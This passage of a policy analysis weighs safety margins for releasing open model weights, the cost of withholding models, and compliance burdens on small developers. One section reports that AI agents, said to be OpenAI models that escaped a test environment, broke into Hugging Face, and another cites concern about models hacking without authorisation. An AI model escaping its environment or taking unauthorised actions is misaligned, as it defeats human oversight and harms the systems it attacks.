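The policy's status is also unclear. 观察者网 reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, though copies continued to circulate. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the document, changed its mind about the policy, or had some other reason.

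### Absolute margins and marginal-risk tests

With an absolute margin, a developer publishes a model only if it tests far enough below the red line. In a marginal-risk test, the developer compares the model with the best one that people can already download and publishes it if it adds little. If *B* is the best available open-weight model's score and *k* is the increase the developer will accept, the two rules are:

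- Absolute margin: publish if *S* < *R* − *m*.
- Marginal-risk test: publish if *S* ≤ *B* + *k*.

The rules produce these results on the invented scale used earlier, with a red line at 80, a trigger line at 65 and an accepted increase of 4 points.

| Best open-weight model | New model | Absolute margin | Marginal-risk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | Publish | Hold back |
| 60 | 64 | Publish | Publish |
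| 76 | 78 | Hold back | Publish |
| 85 | 84 | Hold back | Publish |

Either rule can be over-inclusive. The marginal-risk test holds back the model at 55 because it is a large improvement, although it is well short of dangerous. The absolute margin holds back the model at 84, although anyone can already download a better one. The model at 84 is dangerous, so withholding it isn't over-inclusion in the strict sense, but doing so prevents little harm.

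The two tests estimate different parts of the stopping rule. A model's distance from the red line determines *p*, the chance that it is dangerous. The availability of similar models affects *A*, the harm that withholding the model would prevent. A developer needs both tests, because using only one means assuming the result of the other.

The main objection to marginal-risk tests is that a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. If the best open-weight model scores 60 and each new release adds 4 points, every release passes, and the fifth reaches the red line at 80. With a typical elicitation gap of 5 points, a determined user could already get the fourth, which scores 76, past that line. The absolute margin would have stopped the second release, at 68. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider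 absolute risk as well.

Imprecise tests make small increases in capability from one release to the next harder to see. Some of the tests of gpt-oss had confidence intervals several percentage points wide. A developer who publishes a model whenever it shows no clear difference from existing ones could raise scores by a few points each time without noticing.

Defenders of the marginal-risk test can reply that one developer's refusal to release a slightly more capable model doesn't stop others from releasing one. If one developer publishes a model that scores 78, the rest add little safety by withholding models that score 77. This reply is strong when dangerous weights are already public, but weaker before then, because every developer can use it to justify following the least careful one.

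The result also depends on the choice of baseline models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, which favours caution. A developer who instead counted hosted frontier models as already available would approve more releases, but would ignore the safeguards that make those models harder to misuse.

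DeepSeek's policy combines the two approaches. The company compares a release with other models to decide how closely to examine it, and applies the absolute margin at the top tier. It also commits to recording both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to risk, which 程 lists among five things each risk estimate must include. The cumulative figure could show that small increases in risk are adding up, but this helps only if the committee is willing to refuse a release because of it.

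### Which delays a margin caused

We can count a delay as a cost of over-inclusion only if we know that the model tested below the red line, that the developer would have released it sooner if the duties had begun at the red line itself, and that the model stays harmless however well people elicit its capabilities. The developer's stated reason can settle the second condition, but confirming the third may take years. The best-known delays don't meet all three conditions.

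| Delay | Stated reason | Evidence that a margin caused it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, July 2025 | More safety tests | None; a developer would need such tests even without a margin |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Security concerns | None in the reported reason |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Safeguards below the required standard | None in the reported reason |

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, amid a wider industry push to let safety measures catch up with increasingly autonomous systems, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). That explanation does not mention a test result just below a capability threshold. If a developer holds a model back because of how it behaves, narrowing the threshold's safety margin would not speed up its release.

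Anthropic's case is slightly harder to classify. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed the public release and limited use by its own staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the classifiers meant to detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes a different delay, also attributed to safeguards, which moved the next model's pretraining (the first main stage of training) from November to January.

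A delay over safeguards could still be a cost of over-inclusion if the model needed them only because it fell inside the margin and later proved harmless. Nothing in Amodei's reported explanation suggests this. He treated the danger as real, arguing that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help bad actors or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

None of the releases described here is a documented case of a developer withholding weights because of a margin alone. That is weak evidence that it never happens, since a company has little reason to announce a model it has decided not to publish. DeepSeek's policy would do little to change this, because it requires the company to publish a statement of the evaluation only with each model it releases. A model withheld under L3 might never get one, and the analysis that could show whether the margin was too wide would stay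 in DeepSeek's internal records.

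## What is lost when open weights come late or not at all?

When a developer withholds the weights of a harmless model, users lose only the benefits they can't get elsewhere. Many could use a hosted version of the same model, and others could download a rival that is nearly as good. The loss is therefore usually far smaller than the total value of open models, although a few users have no good alternative.

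### What hosted access can replace

| Benefit of having the weights | Would a hosted version serve instead? |
|---|---|
| Lower prices | Partly; no other company could undercut the developer |
| Private and local use | Often not, if data must stay in-house or the user can't risk losing access |
| Adaptation by small firms | Often, if the developer offers hosted fine-tuning |
| Safety and interpretability research | Not for work on the model's internals, though an older open model may do |
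| Defensive security | Only if the developer exempts defenders from its filters and they can share their data |

Open weights lower prices mainly by letting companies compete to host the same model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that in 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. The paper also reports that open models cost $0.23 per million tokens on average and closed ones $1.86. A developer's own price isn't always so low. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, before publishing the weights, at close to frontier prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run on Kimi K3 than on OpenAI's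 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cheap open models also limit what closed developers can charge, as Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues. It compares MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. Withholding one open model would weaken that limit only if the remaining ones were much worse or more expensive.

Some users can't send their data to an outside company, and others can't risk losing access to a model. Open weights serve both groups, because users can run a downloaded copy themselves and nobody else can switch it off. Hosted models lack this protection. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic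 Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

However, few people can run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Taboga expects only a small subset of AI buyers to have the chips and staff to turn published weights into a working service. People with ordinary computers depend on smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that these have matched frontier performance within a year.

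A small firm can download an open-weight model and adapt it to its own data. Without the weights, it could often do the same through hosted fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model for a customer but keeps the weights. Thinking Machines Lab lists hosted fine-tuning as a possible stage on the way to open release, along with monitored access and vetting of defenders. The firm would still depend on the developer's prices and rules, and the developer could change or retire the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that open weights avoid this last problem.

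Researchers use open models heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers since 2023 that used a language model as a research tool or object of study. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one. Of the papers that used several families, 87% included at least one open-weight family. Not all of these researchers needed the weights. A sociologist sorting interview transcripts could use a hosted model, but someone studying a model's internal calculations could not. An older open model is enough for much of this work, but not for studying how more capable models differ.

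The best-documented case of a need for open weights comes from defensive security. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use hosted frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and adds that no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

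An exemption from the filters would have solved the first problem but not the second. GLM-5.2 was also the open-weight model most capable of cyberattack when AISI ran its tests, so a wide margin might have kept it from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

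### What open models are worth in total

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have measured the economic impact of advanced open-weight models. The most detailed estimate comes from Nagle and Yue, who combined daily prices and usage from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 with four measures of model performance. The market they studied is paid access to language models through software, excluding chatbot subscriptions, and OpenRouter handled just under 1% of it.

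For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less. Where one existed, they calculated what users would have saved by moving all their traffic to it. The median reduction in total spending was 70.6%, with a range of 57% to 80% depending on how they chose among suitable open models. They applied the median to a global market of $35.1 billion, which they extrapolated from a survey of 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. This gave their main estimate of $24.8 billion in possible savings for 2025. Other estimates of the market's size and the percentage saved give a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

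The $24.8 billion figure assumes that OpenRouter's users are typical and that only price and test scores matter. But users also cared about other things. Alibaba's Qwen 235B outscored GPT-4.1 in science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 received far more traffic. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found little correlation between a model's price and its total use. Nagle and Yue accept that customers may have good reasons to stay with closed models, such as legal accountability or the work of adapting their software to a new model. If so, some of the $24.8 billion pays for real advantages.

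A bigger problem for estimating the cost of withholding is that the $24.8 billion consists of savings users could have made but didn't, and withholding a model can't take those away. Nagle and Yue also made a more relevant estimate, that users of open models would pay an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year if open models disappeared and they had to buy the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. This is much smaller partly because open models had only about a fifth of the traffic, and partly because some closed models are cheap too. Nagle is also advising chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. His summary for the foundation, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), gives both figures but focuses on the larger one.

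The reverse calculation follows earlier work such as Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), which values free software by what its users would have to spend to replace it. Results for software don't transfer directly to models. A company can run another copy of a free program for almost nothing, but somebody has to pay for computing power every time a model answers. If a widely used program disappeared, its users might have to rebuild it, whereas users of an open model can usually buy a similar one the same day. A leading model is also often out of date within months.

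Even so, $1.23 billion is probably too low for today. It leaves out models that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned models, and research that builds on open weights. It also assumes that closed developers wouldn't raise their prices if their open competitors vanished. The market has also grown. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Over that time, the share going to closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 64% to 23%. The rest includes some closed models from other companies, so the open share is less than 77%.

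Open models can also do more valuable work now. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that closed developers sell their models for. The savings could easily be ten times the 2025 figure by now, though nobody appears to have repeated the calculation.

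Estimates of the value of AI in general are larger still. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates a benefit of $172 billion a year in 2026, based on experiments in which American adults said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. But somebody who can't download one particular open model still has every other model, so this total is almost no help in estimating the cost of withholding one.

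### How soon a similar model appears

The loss lasts only until somebody else releases an open model that is just as good. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was about three months. The gap is wider for cyberattack capabilities. AISI measured it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI found six to seven months in October 2026. The lag in real work may be longer than these tests suggest if developers train their models to do well on familiar tests.

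If a developer withholds a model at the frontier, users might therefore wait about four months for an open equivalent. The wait would be shorter if the withheld model only matched the best open ones. In July 2025, eleven days before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba published a Qwen model that scores about five points higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A year later, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 appeared within five days, according to the investor Tunguz.

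A model with a similar score may not fully replace one that is withheld. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compares how often people downloaded recent open models with a target for models of similar size. The larger gpt-oss model and one from Nvidia reached about 17 to 20 times their targets. Many users evidently wanted gpt-oss despite the stronger Qwen model, perhaps because it was fast, ran on modest hardware or came from an American company. Had OpenAI withheld it, the index would have shown no loss to these users.

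### The cost of withholding one model

A rough estimate of the loss from withholding one harmless model is:

Loss = *V* × *b* × *t* × *h*

*V* is what all open models are worth to their users in a year. *b* is the share of this value that depends on having the withheld model instead of the next-best open one. *t* is the delay in years, which ends when the developer publishes the model or a rival matches it, whichever comes first. *h* is the share of the benefit that goes to users who can't use a hosted version.

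Here *V* is $1.23 billion, Nagle and Yue's upper figure. The other values are assumptions: the model adds 10% to the value of open models, the delay is four months, and a quarter of the benefit goes to users who need the weights. The loss is then $1.23 billion × 0.10 × ⅓ × 0.25, or about $10 million. The table shows the loss under different assumptions.

| Case | *V* | *b* | Delay | *h* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
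| Starting assumptions | $1.23 billion | 10% | 4 months | 25% | $10 million |
| A rival matches the model in two weeks | $1.23 billion | 10% | ½ month | 25% | $1.3 million |
| The developer offers no hosted version | $1.23 billion | 10% | 4 months | 100% | $41 million |
| Open models are now worth ten times as much | $12.3 billion | 10% | 4 months | 25% | $103 million |
| As above, but every open developer holds back for a year | $12.3 billion | 30% | 12 months | 25% | $920 million |

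At $10 million, withholding one model costs several times The Future Society's estimate for the basic compliance duties, but less than 1% of what that group expected a 10^26 model to cost. If every developer has to hold back, users have no new open model to switch to, so the loss is much larger than a study of a single company's decision would show.

The weakest part of the calculation is the match between *V* and *h*. Nagle and Yue measured the savings of people who use open models through OpenRouter, where the models are already hosted. Most of these people could switch to a version hosted by the developer, though they might pay more without competing hosts. The users who most need the weights, such as Hugging Face's security staff, hardly appear in *V*. The formula therefore indicates the rough size of the price savings, but the loss to researchers, defenders and people with confidential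 data needs a separate estimate, which nobody has made.

A delay may also become permanent. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to developers. They conclude that developers publish weights mainly for longer-term reasons. If one of those reasons is to have others build on their model, a developer whose rival publishes first may decide not to publish at all. Users would then lose little, because they would have the rival's model.

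### Why fast substitution also reduces the safety benefit

A rival's release ends the loss to harmless users, but it also gives malicious users a similar model. If the rival takes four months, withholding the weights keeps the capability from both groups for about four months. If it takes two weeks, harmless users lose very little and the public gains only two weeks of protection. When the loss to harmless users and the harm prevented shrink in the same proportion, the best safety margin stays the same width, but setting it wrongly does less damage.

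The two may not shrink equally, because a very short delay may give defenders too little time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A two-week delay might be useless to an organisation that takes a month to update its software, while a four-month delay could be enough.

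How long withholding a model's weights delays others from getting similar abilities also depends on how far ahead the model is. AISI cautions that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. If rivals can't easily repeat such a jump, withholding the weights protects people for longer but also makes harmless users wait longer.

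### Would users switch to models from another country?

A common objection to wide margins is that if American developers hold back, users will download Chinese models instead. Chinese models are available and popular. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that cumulative downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion a year later, while those of American models rose from 177 million to 723 million. By February 2026, developers were basing 70% of new adapted versions on Chinese models. Among the most-used open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens reached 72.7% in January 2026.

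Download totals exaggerate how much this matters for dangerous capabilities. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, and about three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Most of these are presumably far below any red line, so a capability margin would not affect them. The OpenRouter figures are more relevant because they measure use and include many larger models, but they cover one marketplace and only the ten most-used open models each month.

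The figures also don't establish that American restraint caused the shift. Lambert and Brand link it to the release of strong Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In research, part of the growth comes from Chinese scientists choosing Chinese models. Dunivin found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in 2026 among papers that used only one model family. After adjusting for other differences, Chinese open models appeared in 37.1% of papers with a Chinese-affiliated author and 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Other open models appeared in 18.5% of the papers with no visible link, twice the share for Chinese ones.

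There is better evidence that individual users will switch when they have a reason. Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Hugging Face, an American company, turned to a Chinese model in an emergency because hosted models refused the work. Other customers, such as banks and hospitals, may distrust foreign models or need a supplier they can hold legally responsible. They would lose more if an American developer withheld its weights, because they are less willing to use a Chinese substitute.

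The objection, like the case for marginal-risk tests, is strongest when people can already download an equally capable model. Withholding the American model then mainly deprives cautious users of an option they trusted. The objection also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish. DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights and the plans of Alibaba and Tencent to weaken their models' cyberattack abilities suggest that some may publish less, or publish less capable versions. If developers in both countries withheld their models, users would lose more because they would have few alternatives, but the withholding would also protect people for longer.

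## Do wide margins favour large developers over small ones?

Wide margins threaten small developers more than large ones, because assessing a model costs about the same whoever built it. How much more depends mainly on which firms the rules cover, and nobody appears to have measured the effect for AI. Users lose little when one developer withholds a model, as long as others offer something similar. If wide margins drive small developers out of business, users will have fewer alternatives and will lose more each time a model is wrongly withheld.

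### Why the same duty weighs more on a small firm

Suppose two developers each have a model just inside the margin. One earns $10 million a year and the other $5 billion. Each pays $1.5 million for an assessment, close to The Future Society's estimate of what the basic duties cost for a very large model, and each releases its model four weeks late. The small developer spends $3 million a month more than it earns and has $18 million in the bank. The large developer expected the new model to add $250 million a year to its revenue.

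| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 million | $5 billion |
| Cost of the assessment | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Assessment as a share of revenue | 15% | 0.03% |
| Cost of the four-week delay | $2.8 million in cash | $19 million in lost revenue |
| Delay as a share of revenue | 28% | 0.4% |

The assessment costs the small developer 500 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the large developer. The delay costs the large developer more in dollars, but it still earns revenue from its older models in the meantime. The small developer spends nearly a quarter of its cash before it has a new product to show investors. A three-month delay would use up half of its cash even if the assessment were free.

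Hiring staff for compliance is also a greater burden for small developers. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage expected a large company to need at most three more people to meet the draft's rules on systemic risk: a programme manager, a lawyer and an engineer. Three people would be 0.1% of a company with 3,000 staff but 10% of a start-up with 30. Brundage also assumed that the company was already taking reasonable steps to assess and reduce major risks, so a start-up that wasn't would need more than three.

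Money can't always buy a quick assessment either. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Brundage adds that most evaluators specialise in one kind of risk, so a developer may need several. Evaluators with little time have good reason to start with the most capable models. A large company can use its own specialists while it waits, but a start-up may have none and may wait longer.

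A deadline for testing is one way to protect start-ups from the queue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed American framework in which government evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models before release. If they missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That would limit how much cash a start-up spends while waiting, but some dangerous models could be released untested. The Institute also points out that there are only about five frontier labs, few enough for the government to do the assessments itself instead of relying on a private industry that would have to start from scratch.

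Fixed costs also multiply when rules differ from place to place. American states and foreign governments disagree about key definitions and which developers to cover, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A large legal department can keep track of several versions of a rule much more easily than a start-up's only lawyer.

### How the width of the margin matters

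Models well below the frontier are relatively cheap to build, so a lower threshold covers developers with less money. According to The Future Society's figures, complying with the basic duties costs about 19 times as large a share of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations as in one trained with 10^26. The share could be even larger for smaller projects. If a start-up spent $2 million adapting an existing model for biology and then had to pay $1.5 million for an assessment, its costs would rise by 75%.

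But a start-up can have more money than its revenue suggests. A company with $10 million in revenue that trained a model at 10^26 operations would have raised far more from investors than the duties cost. The delay might still hurt it, but the cost of the assessment wouldn't. Fixed costs are the greatest threat to developers that reach the trigger line cheaply, by specialising or building on somebody else's model. A compute threshold can miss these developers entirely, whereas a wide capability margin is likely to include them.

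### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both spare most small developers. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and apply their heaviest duties only to developers that earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. New York originally defined a large developer by compute and switched to this revenue test in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

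| Duty under the amended RAISE Act | Over $500 million in revenue | Smaller frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report for each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
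| File ownership details and help pay for the regulator | Yes | No |

A smaller developer's transparency report can be very short. It needs the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date and its intended uses. Incident reporting takes more preparation, partly because the deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research, but California does not.

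The lower penalties are minor for a large developer, since $3 million is 0.06% of a year's revenue for a company earning $5 billion. Anthropic's framework would instead have penalties grow with a company's worldwide revenue. Such penalties can deter a large company without bankrupting a small one.

The drawback of the revenue test is under-inclusion. A start-up could raise $2 billion and train a dangerous model, but if it sold nothing, it would not have to publish how it tests for catastrophic risk. The test also relies on the previous year's revenue, so a developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would escape the heaviest duties until January 2028. That delay matters because, at the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported, the length of task that frontier models can complete grows about tenfold in a year.

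Counting compute can also be difficult for small firms. New York counts the original training run together with later modifications, so a start-up that adapts a very large open-weight model may have to work out whether it is now a frontier developer. Under the revenue test, a start-up that gets this wrong is exposed to a short report and incident reporting, not the full set of duties.

Anthropic's June proposal tries to include well-funded start-ups. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The start-up with $2 billion and no sales would probably be covered once it spent the money, but a small team that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would not be. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests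 that a threshold based on capability may then make sense.

### Is size a good guide to risk?

The EU reduces some duties for small and mid-sized firms, but it has no general revenue exemption for models with systemic risk. Brundage criticised even the reductions in the second draft of the EU Code. That draft set a target for larger companies to spend 10% of all research hours on exploratory safety research, but the target was zero for small and medium-sized firms and for developers that release only open-source models. Brundage saw no safety reason for the difference.

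He agrees that larger companies generally have larger and riskier models, but says legislators had treated this loose correlation as a fixed principle. Under the draft, a company that offered a model through its own servers would have had to test it for misuse, while one that published the same model's weights would not have needed any staff to do so. This result could be perverse, because only the developer of the hosted model can still correct a mistake. The final Code dropped the percentage targets, but the objection applies equally to a revenue threshold, which exempts a small firm regardless of what its model can do.

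Each way of deciding who must meet the heaviest duties makes different mistakes with small developers.

| Who is covered | Small developers with harmless models | Small developers with dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone above a compute threshold | Caught if the model is large | Missed if the model is small |
| Only those that also have high revenue (California, New York) | Mostly spared | Missed until revenue passes $500 million |
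| Those that also have high revenue or research spending (Anthropic's proposal) | Mostly spared | Missed if the model was cheap to build |
| Everyone above a compute threshold, with some lighter duties for small firms (EU) | Caught, at a lower cost | Caught if the model is large, but with fewer checks |
| Everyone above a trigger line for capability | Caught more often as the margin widens | Caught unless the elicitation gap exceeds the margin |

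The stopping rule, which helps to judge how much special treatment small firms deserve, doesn't include revenue. The assessment costs $1.5 million for a firm of any size, and a dangerous model can do as much harm whether a small or a large firm built it. Size matters only indirectly. A duty may force a small firm to close, so its customers lose a supplier. A small firm's hosted model may also have fewer users, including malicious ones, but this doesn't limit misuse once anyone can download the weights.

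Suppose the assessment has a 10% chance of closing a start-up whose survival is worth $50 million to its customers. This risk raises the expected cost of the duty from $1.5 million to $6.5 million. If catching a dangerous model averts harm worth $150 million, the margin should stop where 4.3% of models are dangerous, rather than where 1% are. With the elicitation gaps from the first worked example, the best margin shrinks from 16.6 points to 13.6.

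On these invented figures, small firms should get a somewhat narrower margin, but nothing close to an exemption. The best margin falls to zero only when the expected cost of the duty reaches about $126 million. A full exemption is even harder to justify, because it also spares small developers whose models test above the red line. It is easier to justify if the exempt firms rarely have such models. That is probably true of most small firms today, but it becomes less certain as powerful models get cheaper to build.

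### Evidence from data protection law

The best-studied recent rule with large fixed costs is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites' use of outside technology suppliers for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained the most market share.

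By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, although they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Anyone who had measured only the first few weeks would have overestimated the lasting effect. The same could happen with AI if companies are cautious at first but become less so once they learn what regulators expect.

Small AI developers may be less likely to lose business in the way that small suppliers to websites did. Websites could break the law through the suppliers they chose, so well-known names were the safer choice. The EU Code and the American state laws place most of their duties on the developer, so customers have less reason to avoid small developers. But a bank or hospital may still prefer a supplier that can show extensive safety documentation, and small developers would then lose sales even if the rules exempted them.

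Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect on new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave the market, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of users' app choices and developers' decisions to enter the market, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. This is largely because it is hard to predict which apps will succeed, so when fewer developers try, there are fewer unexpected hits.

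That argument could apply to AI start-ups, whose successes are also hard to predict, but the app study's numbers almost certainly don't apply to frontier models. The GDPR reached a huge number of tiny apps, many of which earned next to nothing, so their developers could give up over even a small cost. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and its developer won't abandon it over a $1.5 million assessment. The app study is more useful as a warning about what could happen if a wide capability margin reached thousands of small specialised models.

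### Firms that stay just below a threshold

Exempting small firms avoids some of these losses but gives firms a reason to stay small. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) finds far more French firms just below that limit than just above it in data from 1995 to 2007. From this bunching, it estimates that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. It puts the total loss at 3.4% of GDP when wages are slow to fall, but at 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

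An AI developer has much less reason to stop at $499 million in revenue than French firms had to stay below their employee limit. Suppose crossing the threshold brings duties that cost $5 million a year. A developer that could grow by 50% next year would have to give up about $250 million in sales to avoid them. Many French firms near the limit could grow by only a few employees a year, so the duties were large compared with the growth they gave up.

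Bunching below a compute threshold is more plausible, because a developer can end a training run slightly early and lose very little capability. It then escapes the rule, even though it is no smaller and its model is not much safer.

### Why nobody has measured the effect for AI

Researchers have had little time to measure how AI rules affect entry or investment. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, New York has not begun enforcing its law, and the EU gained its enforcement powers in August. Investment in AI has also been growing so fast that a rule could discourage some of it while the total kept rising.

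The small number of developers is a more lasting problem. Suppose five new companies a year would normally train their first model above a threshold, and a rule cut that to two or three, the same proportional fall that Janssen and colleagues found for apps. If the number varied randomly around its average, one year of data would have only a 29% chance of showing a statistically convincing fall. Four years would raise the chance to 79%, but by then the technology and the rules would have changed. Researchers could learn more from what start-ups spend on compliance, how long they wait for evaluators and whether investors withdraw because of the rules.

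### The dispute over regulatory capture

With so little evidence, much of the argument has been about motives. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law for frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast developers could use AI to build its own successors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them for their own benefit.

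Sacks's argument is about fixed costs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that "big labs can absorb" them, especially when they sell a single family of models. He thinks the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now adopting. If each custom model needed its own assessment, a firm with 20 of them would pay $30 million at the price used above, while a large lab could spread the cost of one assessment over millions of users.

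Sacks also objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the leading models, in remarks reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Frontier training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so that gap is about three years of progress. He had made a similar complaint in October about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but he expected it eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley.

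The word "eventually" is fair if the threshold never moves, since Kumar and Manning forecast that the total number of models above 10^25 operations will more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Sacks would be largely right about a law that used only a compute threshold. But Anthropic's June framework also included a financial test, which would exempt any developer with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. That covers nearly all the start-ups Sacks has in mind. Anthropic also asks the government to review the criteria at least once a year, so the threshold could change as frontier models advance.

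Other critics see a commercial motive behind Anthropic's warnings. In the opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon*, Eric Miller argues that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small developers free of such burdens, and that everyone loses when a chief executive can build a "protective moat" around a business. His prediction about breakthroughs is debatable for frontier models, which need enormous amounts of compute, but more plausible for specialised ones.

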